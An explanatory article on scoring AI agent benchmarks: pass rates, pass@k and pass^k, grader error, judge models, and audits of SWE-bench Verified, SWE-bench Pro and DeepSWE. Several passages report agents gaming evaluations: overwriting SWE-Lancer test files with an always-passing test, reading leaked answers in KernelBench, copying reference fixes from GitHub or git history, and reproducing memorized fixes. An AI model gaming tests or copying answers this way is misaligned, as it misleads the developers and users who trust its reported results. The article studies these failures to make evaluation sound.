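# Success rates, test pass rates, answer accuracy and judge-model scores in the evaluation of AI agents

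## What an agent's score counts and who does the grading

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, clicking through websites or querying a database, and uses the result of each action to choose the next one. Developers and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. They usually publish the result as a single percentage. Two agents that score 60% on different benchmarks may have little in common, because the percentage depends on what the benchmark counts as completing a task and on who or what checks the work.

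Scoring was simpler when models were only given exams, because a multiple-choice question has one right answer. An agent may produce a changed database, a patch to a codebase or a long report, and someone has to write a rule for grading the result. That rule can be wrong, and its errors don't necessarily cancel out. They can raise or lower the score, and sometimes they change which of two agents scores higher.

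### From an attempt to a score

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 office tasks described in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. In one type of task, a shopper wants a refund for part of an order. The task consists of the shopper's request, some facts that the shopper gives only if the agent asks, the shop's policy, and a set of checks that the agent never sees. The environment is a simulated shop with databases in a known starting state, tools for reading and changing them, and a program that plays the shopper.

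The agent now talks to the shopper, looks up the order and makes changes. The full record of its messages, its tool calls and what came back is the trajectory. What the databases hold when the conversation ends is the final state. A grader then turns the attempt into a verdict. Here the grader is a set of small programs, each of which returns 1 or 0. Is the order in the right state? Did the refund go through? Did every other customer's record stay as it was? Li and colleagues multiply the answers together:

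verdict = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

An attempt therefore fails if it gets a single 0. The benchmark's score is the average of these results, taken first over repeated attempts at each task and then over all the tasks.

The grader checks the database because the agent's account is weak evidence of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, though the database may not contain a reservation. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid actions that changed the records, so neither the closing message nor the tool calls would have revealed the failure.

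An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs its loop of actions. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 programming tasks with two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% with one and 34.9% with the other.

### Four families of scores

Most published agent scores come from one of four kinds of grading.

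- Success by final state: a script inspects what the agent left behind. In the customer-service benchmark of Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the database must end up identical to a stored target.
- Test pass rate: the agent writes code and the grader runs a test suite on it. SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, counts a task as solved only if the patch passes all the required tests.
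- Answer accuracy: a program compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, works this way.
- Judge-model score: a second language model reads the attempt and grades it, often against written criteria. It might decide whether a support agent explained a refund clearly.

Scripts and tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid solutions that their authors did not foresee. Judge models handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human grades. Human experts remain the usual standard for checking the other graders, but they are too slow and expensive to grade everything.

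A benchmark can also mix graders. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists how ten well-known benchmarks grade agents. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses four methods: matching a whole answer, looking for a fragment of an answer, asking a judge model, and checking the state of the site. Its single headline percentage averages results from methods with quite different weaknesses.

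The metrics are hard to tell apart by name. Yao and colleagues call the result of their database check a "success rate". *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses "mean pass rate" for the database checks of Thinkingbox-Bench, which involve no unit tests. Bjarnason and colleagues run unit tests and report a "resolution rate". In *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of jobs from the labor market, "completion rate" and "pass rate" both refer to jobs that meet every required criterion, while a separate "rubric score" is based on the share of criteria met.

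The difference between meeting all the criteria and meeting a share of them matters more than the choice of word. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use "pass rate" for the share of problems whose tests all pass. They point out that the paper introducing APPS, an earlier dataset, also reported the percentage of individual tests passed, because so few programs passed them all. An agent that passes nine out of ten tests on every problem scores 0% on the first measure and 90% on the second.

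### False passes, false fails and validity

A grader can pass an attempt that did not do the task (a false pass) or fail one that did (a false fail). To find out how often each happens, someone has to carefully check which attempts in a sample succeeded and compare the results with the grader's verdicts.

Suppose a grader checks 100 attempts, of which 60 really succeeded. It passes 57 of the 60 successes and 4 of the 40 failures. Precision is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, so low precision means that many of the passes are false. Here it is 57 out of 61, or 93%. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader passed, and it is low when the grader fails many of them. Here it is 57 out of 60, or 95%.

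The grader and the checker agreed on 93 attempts out of 100. Raw agreement flatters a grader when most attempts have the same outcome, though: if an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a grader that passes everything agrees with the checker on 90% of attempts without looking at any of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, write it for pass/fail verdicts as

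κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. To get pₑ, multiply the two pass shares together, multiply the two fail shares together, and add. In the example that is 0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40, or 0.52, and kappa comes to 0.85. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the grader that passes everything gets 0.

Kappa counts false passes and false fails alike, so it doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low, and that needs to be reported separately. Zhang and colleagues had coding agents write graders for other agents' tasks and found that these graders erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Other graders err more often by accepting incorrect solutions.

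Zhu and colleagues use the term outcome validity for the requirement that an agent passes only if it did the task. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, violated this requirement. It includes a technique in which the attacker makes the database pause and learns something from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query, even if it never triggered a pause. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5%.

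Their other requirement is task validity, which means that an agent should be able to solve a task if, and only if, it has the skill the task is meant to test. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors, at one point left the correct results in the processor's memory, where a program could read them instead of computing them. Such a program would pass a comparison with the correct output, but the pass would not be evidence of skill at writing fast code. A task is also invalid if an agent can have the skill and still fail. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place, so a capable agent could fail by saving the file somewhere else.

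Some flaws violate both requirements. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, seven had problems with outcome validity and seven with task validity.

The two kinds of flaw call for different checks. Re-grading a sample of attempts measures outcome validity by estimating false passes and false fails. It can miss a leaked answer completely, because the final result is correct. To find leaked answers, someone has to read the trajectories.

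### What grading errors do to the average

The 100 attempts above already contain the general formula. The grader passed 61 of them, made up of 57 real successes and 4 failures. Write θ for the true success rate, s for the share of real successes that the grader accepts (the recall), and f for the share of real failures that it accepts. Then, on average,

observed score = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this for judge models, but the derivation also applies to other kinds of grader. With s at 95% and f at 10%, the same grader gives the following results for three agents.

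| True success rate | Observed score | Wrong verdicts | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 9% | 70% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 61% | 7% | 93% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 86.5% | 5.5% | 99% | 0.74 |

In the middle row, the score is off by only one point even though 7% of the verdicts are wrong, because 3 false fails nearly cancel 4 false passes. An accurate score is therefore poor evidence that the grader is accurate. This grader scores weak agents too high, because they have many failures it can pass by mistake, and strong agents too low, because they have many successes it can reject. The errors balance when the true success rate θ equals f / (f + 1 − s), which is 67% for this grader. Lee and colleagues give the example of a laxer judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, for which the errors balance at 75%.

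Precision also changes from row to row, even with the same grader. When the agent rarely succeeds, 30% of the passes are false. A precision figure or kappa measured on one agent will not apply to a much weaker or stronger one.

Grading errors shrink the differences between agents' scores. Two agents with true success rates of 20% and 90% are 70 points apart, but their measured scores are 59.5 points apart. The true gap is multiplied by s − f, here 0.85, where s is the share of correct work that the grader passes and f is the share of incorrect work that it passes. Statisticians call s − f Youden's index. If s and f are the same for every agent, and s is larger than f, the measured scores keep the agents in the right order. Anyone who knows both values can also calculate an agent's true success rate from its measured score.

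A grader can rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose agent A has a true success rate of 62% and agent B has one of 60%. Agent A solves problems in ways that the grader's author did not expect, so the grader accepts only 88% of its successes, compared with 95% of B's. It also wrongly accepts 10% of each agent's failures. Agent A's score is then 0.62 × 0.88 + 0.38 × 0.10, or 58.4%, while agent B's is 61%. The better agent scores 2.6 points lower, and running more tasks would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

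Reversals like this happen with real judges. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models grade answers to biology exam questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind with the first judge and 11.5 points behind with the second, and both 95% confidence intervals ruled out a tie. Youden's index for the first judge was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The judges graded exam answers, not agent runs, and biology was the worse of the two subjects in the main comparison. In mathematics the models were only 0.3 points apart, but the raw scores put Gemma 3 about 4 points behind.

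### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

Even with a perfect grader, an agent's score varies from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run may be due to chance. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero did not remove the variation.

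Repeated runs allow two further metrics. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. At k = 1, both equal the success rate. If an agent has a 70% chance of succeeding at a task on each run, and the runs are independent, pass@4 is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, and pass^4 is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

Pass@k suits work where someone can easily pick out the good attempt. Chen and colleagues used it for short programs with unit tests, and stated that it reports the best of k attempts as chosen by an oracle that knows the tests. One of their models solved 77.5% of problems when they used the tests to choose among 100 programs, and 44.5% when they chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt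 and the agent has to be right every time. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programming business software, omits pass@k on the grounds that engineers care whether an agent works when asked, not whether one of many retries does.

To estimate either metric, an evaluator runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For each task,

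pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. The formulas go through every possible group of k runs and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes. Take a task with 3 successes in 5 runs, and let k be 2. There are 10 pairs of runs. Three pairs contain two successes and one pair contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%.

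Putting the observed rate of 60% straight into the power formulas gives 36% and 84% instead. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased for pass@k, and Milletarì and Kundu show that it overestimates pass^k on average. The gap between the shortcut and the unbiased formula can be large when k is close to n. For a task solved in 19 of 20 runs, the unbiased formula gives a pass^20 of 0%, while the shortcut gives 36%.

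The metric should also be calculated for each task before averaging, because agents with the same overall success rate can have different scores. Suppose two agents both have a 50% success rate. The first has a 50% chance of success on every task, so its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or 6%. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, so its pass^4 is 50%. Their pass@4 figures are 94% and 50%. The overall average can't distinguish the two agents and gives only a lower limit on pass^k. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k is at least the mean success rate raised to the power k when that rate varies. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the same difference with a consistency score, which is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. The first agent gets 0 and the second gets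 1.

Real agents fall in between. One configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues ran had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. Its average therefore largely reflects a mix of tasks it nearly always solves and tasks it almost never solves. Li and colleagues report that on Thinkingbox-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B has a success rate of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89.4% and a pass^20 of 10.9%. Claude Opus 5 leads it by about 15 points on success rate, at 66.5%, and by nearly 37 points on pass^20, at 47.5%.

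The choice of k can also determine whether an improvement is visible. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on this kind of task. The success rate rose by between 3.9 and 14.5 points in all five business areas, but the two versions had nearly the same pass@20 scores. They interpret this to mean that the training mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

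Both metrics assume that the k attempts are fresh runs of one task, but some authors use the notation for other things. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) applies pass^k to k different instances of a task type. An agent with a 78.7% success rate handled all ten instances for only 40.6% of task types. This figure is useful but not comparable with ten reruns of one task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) demonstrates the mistake of entering the number of unit tests in the formula as if each test were an attempt. This gave pass@5 scores of 98% and 100% to two agents that had each submitted one program and passed 40% of its tests.

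Grading errors also distort scores more as k grows. If the grader described earlier, which accepts 10% of failures and 95% of successes, errs independently on each run, an agent that never does the task would have a pass@20 of 88%, and one that always does it would have a pass^20 of 36%. A script that makes the same mistake every time on a given task distorts the scores less. If it wrongly accepts failures on 10% of tasks and wrongly rejects successes on 5%, the two figures stay at 10% and 95% however many runs there are.

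## Unit tests as the grader in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The best-known test pass rates for coding agents come from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, and from two later benchmarks with the same design, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Their tasks are taken from real changes to open-source projects, and most of the tests were written by the projects' own developers. This saves work, because nobody has to write a new grader for each task. But the developers wrote those tests to confirm one fix, while a benchmark needs tests that accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one.

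### How a merged change becomes a task

Open-source projects on GitHub keep a public list of issues, which are bug reports and requests. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with new tests to show that the change works. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it. SWE-bench uses merged pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, limited to those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.

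Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, describe what each task contains. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the merge. It does not get the developer's own fix (the reference fix) or the two sets of tests that will grade its work:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix. They check whether the agent has solved the problem.
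- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the reference fix. They check whether the agent has broken something that used to work.

When the agent finishes, the grader applies the agent's patch to the old code, runs both sets of tests and reads the results from a log. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example of a test that can fail a reasonable fix. A date-selection widget in the web framework Django crashed when someone submitted a very large year, month or day. The developer's fix made the widget return the text "0-0-0" in that case, and the test checks for exactly that text, but the issue does not specify a return value. An agent could reasonably return the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, and fail the test even though the crash was fixed.

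OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks like this. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people reviewing each one. According to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite, the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. The Django widget task is among the 500, nearly half of which come from Django. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could do 39% of the 500 in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour.

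### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and a further team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

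- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow. They enforced a detail of the implementation, so they failed patches that worked but took a different route.
- In 18.8% the tests were too wide. They checked for functionality that was missing from the task description.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, gives an example of a narrow test. A user filed an issue asking for pyreverse, pylint's program for drawing class diagrams, to read Python's type hints. The developer who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and the test file stops with an error before testing any of the agent's code.

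OpenAI's example of a wide test involves `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library sympy. The function finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it missed the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The pull request that fixed this also dealt with two other issues with the function. The task description covers only the missing root, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI saw models fix the missing root correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues.

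The roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be extrapolated to all 500 tasks because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. Tests that reject correct work cause such failures, so the sample was bound to contain a higher share of bad tests than the full benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu measured this effect by having two judge models read each task's description and tests. They flagged a task if both models judged that its tests would reject some reasonable fix. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 leaderboard submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved.

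The 16% is better read as a lower limit, because OpenAI's engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 117 of the 500, or 23%. In an earlier trial on labeled tasks, the judges caught 97% of the SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had unanimously rejected for such tests, and wrongly flagged 4% of the tasks known to be sound. At that rate, false flags would account for only about 16 of the 117. However, the labeled tasks were clear cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

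Both figures are well above an earlier estimate. In June 2025, Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, applying a strict standard to get an upper limit. Six engineers per task still found more, perhaps because reviewers easily overlook an unstated requirement once they have read the reference fix and know what the tests expect.

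### Memorized fixes

The code, issues and fixes behind SWE-bench are public, and half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so current models have very probably trained on some of this material. Researchers call this contamination, and it matters most when the tests require something that the task description leaves out.

In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. An agent that works only from the issue is unlikely to choose that name. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning mentioned that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behavior. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score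 had risen in the previous six months.

Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as raise scores overall. If two models write code equally well but only one has memorized the name of the parameter, only that one will pass the tests.

OpenAI also tested directly for memorized solutions. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference fix and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced a reference fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task description and its fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, so OpenAI had another judge model check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed by hand the ones it published. The experiment shows that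 all three models have memorized some of the tasks, but not how much this raises their scores.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan made such a measurement on older benchmarks of short programs, cited in Ganhotra (2026), *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. They compared the problems most similar to a model's training data with the least similar ones and found performance gaps of between 32% and 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easier. Ganhotra also notes that developers now acknowledge the issue in their announcements. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 marked its SWE-bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote covering both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

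### SWE-bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the reference fixes often change several files. Grading works the same way as in SWE-bench Verified, but the agent receives more information. People wrote a description of each problem, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names and signatures of new functions, so an agent should not have to guess a name like `get_annotation`.

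The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, that found many tests barely checked the requested feature. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the test fails agents that implement the operator "is not one of" correctly. The project's developers had originally made it behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark took its tests from that version rather than the later, corrected one.

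The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The audit distinguishes four main flaws:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt does not specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
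- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the prompt called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

The 30% figure lies between the results of two reviews of 286 tasks, which an automated filter had flagged based on the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts. In one review, OpenAI had AI agents investigate each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Neither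 review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be too low.

The engineers and the AI agents differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. One possible reason is that an overly strict test is easier to notice because it fails sensible patches, while a missing test causes no failure to investigate. An audit that starts from failed attempts will therefore tend to overlook missing tests.

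Low-coverage tests raise scores and the other three flaws mostly lower them, so the 30% can't be added to a score as a correction. Excluding low-coverage cases, roughly 24% of the tasks had flaws that could make correct work fail. An agent that solved every other task and none of these would score about 76%, yet the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed, remembered or looked up the missing details, or the tests may have been less unfair than the reviewers thought.

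Outsiders cannot remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published the results of both audits but not its labels for individual tasks.

The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI. They counted each task once, under its main defect. The last column of the table shows the direction in which each defect usually moves the score.

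| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading setup or container at fault | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Dan and colleagues counted every task with a change to its own files. In 223 of these tasks, only the grading files changed, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the whole project's, and the old version may well have graded correctly most of the time. The pattern in the table is more informative, with defects that cause correct work to fail outnumbering the others by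 403 to 56.

Some of the repaired tasks had failed correct patches over small details. In a task from the security scanner vuls, the instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference fix removes the ".app" ending. Dan and colleagues added the missing requirement to the instructions, following their rule of stating any behavior that the tests check without revealing how the reference fix achieves it. For changes like this one, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix then had to solve the task from the new text alone and pass the hidden tests.

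On the 642 remaining tasks, the eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested score between 87.2% and 99.4%. Claude Opus 5 scores highest, failing only about four tasks. These models are newer, and the repaired instructions also make many tasks easier, so the high scores don't show that the benchmark was at fault for nearly all of the failures on the old version. The researchers closed off the internet and deleted the fixes from the projects' stored history so that the agents could not look up the answers, but the agents could still have memorized them in training.

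Looking up answers was a serious problem in the original version. While preparing the revision, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 passes, or 15.6 percentage points on the 731 tasks. A copied patch passes the tests like any other correct one, so evaluators have to prevent copying in the setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* does this by running agents without network access and deleting all project history after the date of the issue.

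### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro that counted wrong verdicts rather than flawed tasks, which both of OpenAI's audits had counted. Wrong verdicts are closer to what a reader of the score needs to know. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks, for about 900 attempts, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The judge disagreed with the official tests on about 32% of attempts. The tests passed patches that the judge considered wrong in 8.5% of attempts and failed patches that it considered correct in 24%.

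If the total error rate is 32%, the 8.5% for false passes and the 24% for false fails must both be shares of all attempts. VentureBeat instead presents them as the share of wrong patches that the tests accept and the share of correct patches that they reject, which would put the overall error rate between 8.5% and 24%. If both are shares of all attempts, the official score for the sample was about 15.5 points too low, because false fails outnumber false passes by that amount.

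The reliability of the 32% depends on the judge, a language model that Datacurve used as the reference with no human verdicts to support it. A judge that accepts plausible but wrong patches will report correct rejections as false fails. The 900 attempts also cover only 30 tasks, so seven or eight tasks with impossible tests would be enough to produce the whole 24%. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result, because it launched a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, on the same day. VentureBeat points this out and says that independent researchers need to reproduce the findings. It also notes that Datacurve released the data and trajectories needed to do so. The direction of the error is at least consistent with the maintainers' later repairs, which mostly fixed defects that fail correct work.

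Datacurve also looked for copied answers. The SWE-bench Pro containers included each project's full history, which contained the fix. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed, and these attempts made up roughly 25% and 18% of their passes, respectively. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never retrieved it. A leak that only some models use can change a ranking, and in June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis cited this kind of copying as its reason for replacing SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The leak may not explain the whole change, because the switch also brought in new tasks and new graders.

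According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE uses 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 active projects instead of tasks taken from merged pull requests. Each task has a handwritten grader that checks the code's behavior rather than its implementation. The solutions have never been part of the projects, so a model cannot have memorized them from there. According to Datacurve's own judge, the graders produced 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails.

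Hand-written tests can also be wrong. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution through its own grader, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. At first all 113 failed because Kim's machine lacked a piece of software. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could have been a faulty task, a test that fails at random or a change in an outside software package. Two weeks later, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unreliable tests and moved the grading to a clean container. Most configurations stayed within a few points of their old scores, though one gained 9.1 points.

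*TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts (25.7%) are underspecified. The paper calls a requirement ambiguous if it is missing from the prompt and most of the models that passed the official tests ignored it. Underspecification therefore has a different effect here than in SWE-bench Pro, because models that ignored these requirements still passed DeepSWE's tests. In one case, which concerns automatic scrolling in a text display, the tests check only a situation in which both readings of the prompt lead to the same result, so they accept either reading.

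### Wrong patches that pass

A developer can examine a failed patch to judge whether the test was fair, but a wrong patch that passes goes unnoticed unless someone writes the missing test. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this for SWE-bench Verified in *UTBoost*. They had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task, then ran them on the reference fix and on patches from leaderboard agents. Whenever a patch behaved differently from the reference fix, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

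One example comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to points had to handle missing values in x and y. The original test covers only points that are missing both values. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but crashes when only x has missing values, which is common in real data.

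Yu, Zhu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, of which 92 (15.7%) were wrong. They also found 79 wrong patches that had passed because the program that reads the test log could not handle test names longer than one line. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Allowing for overlap, 169 wrong patches had passed. Correcting the results changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0% to devlo's 54.2%, but after the correction both had 53.6%.

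*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found a much larger problem. The team had language models write plausible patches that passed every existing test but contained a subtle fault, and then write new tests to catch those patches. This produced stronger tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. By the team's count, the earlier method had done so for 2%. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or about one in five. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

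A test added to catch wrong patches can also reject correct ones. The main example in *SWE-ABS* is a request to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a text password, and 25 patches passed it without the conversion. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and all 25 fail. The missing conversion may be a real bug, but the request, as the paper summarizes it, only concerns how the password is passed, so the new test is arguably too broad. *SWE-ABS* used models to find and loosen tests that were tied too closely to the reference fix, and a majority vote of three models to decide whether a patch was equivalent to that fix. Its count therefore depends on the models' judgment, unlike the smaller count in *UTBoost*, which was checked by hand.

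*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two other studies with lower figures. In one, which covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong and had passed because of a flaw in how the benchmark validates patches. In the other, researchers examined 251 patches from a single agent by hand and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. None of these percentages includes working patches that a maintainer would reject for other reasons, a problem that the research group METR has studied separately. In the most extreme case of false passes, reported by Zhang and colleagues, a program that solved none of the tasks scored 100% on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

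Aggarwal and Hu also retested 2,186 patches that the top 30 agents had submitted for flagged tasks and that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those tests to drop the unstated requirements, and 61% of the patches then passed. Some of these may still be wrong, since looser tests also accept more incorrect patches. To gauge this effect, the researchers gave the model tests that neither judge had flagged. It left them unchanged when allowed to, but when it was required to loosen them, 29% of the failed patches passed. This suggests that many, but not all, of the patches in the 61% are correct. Counting all of them as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each agent's total, or about 7 to 12 percentage points.

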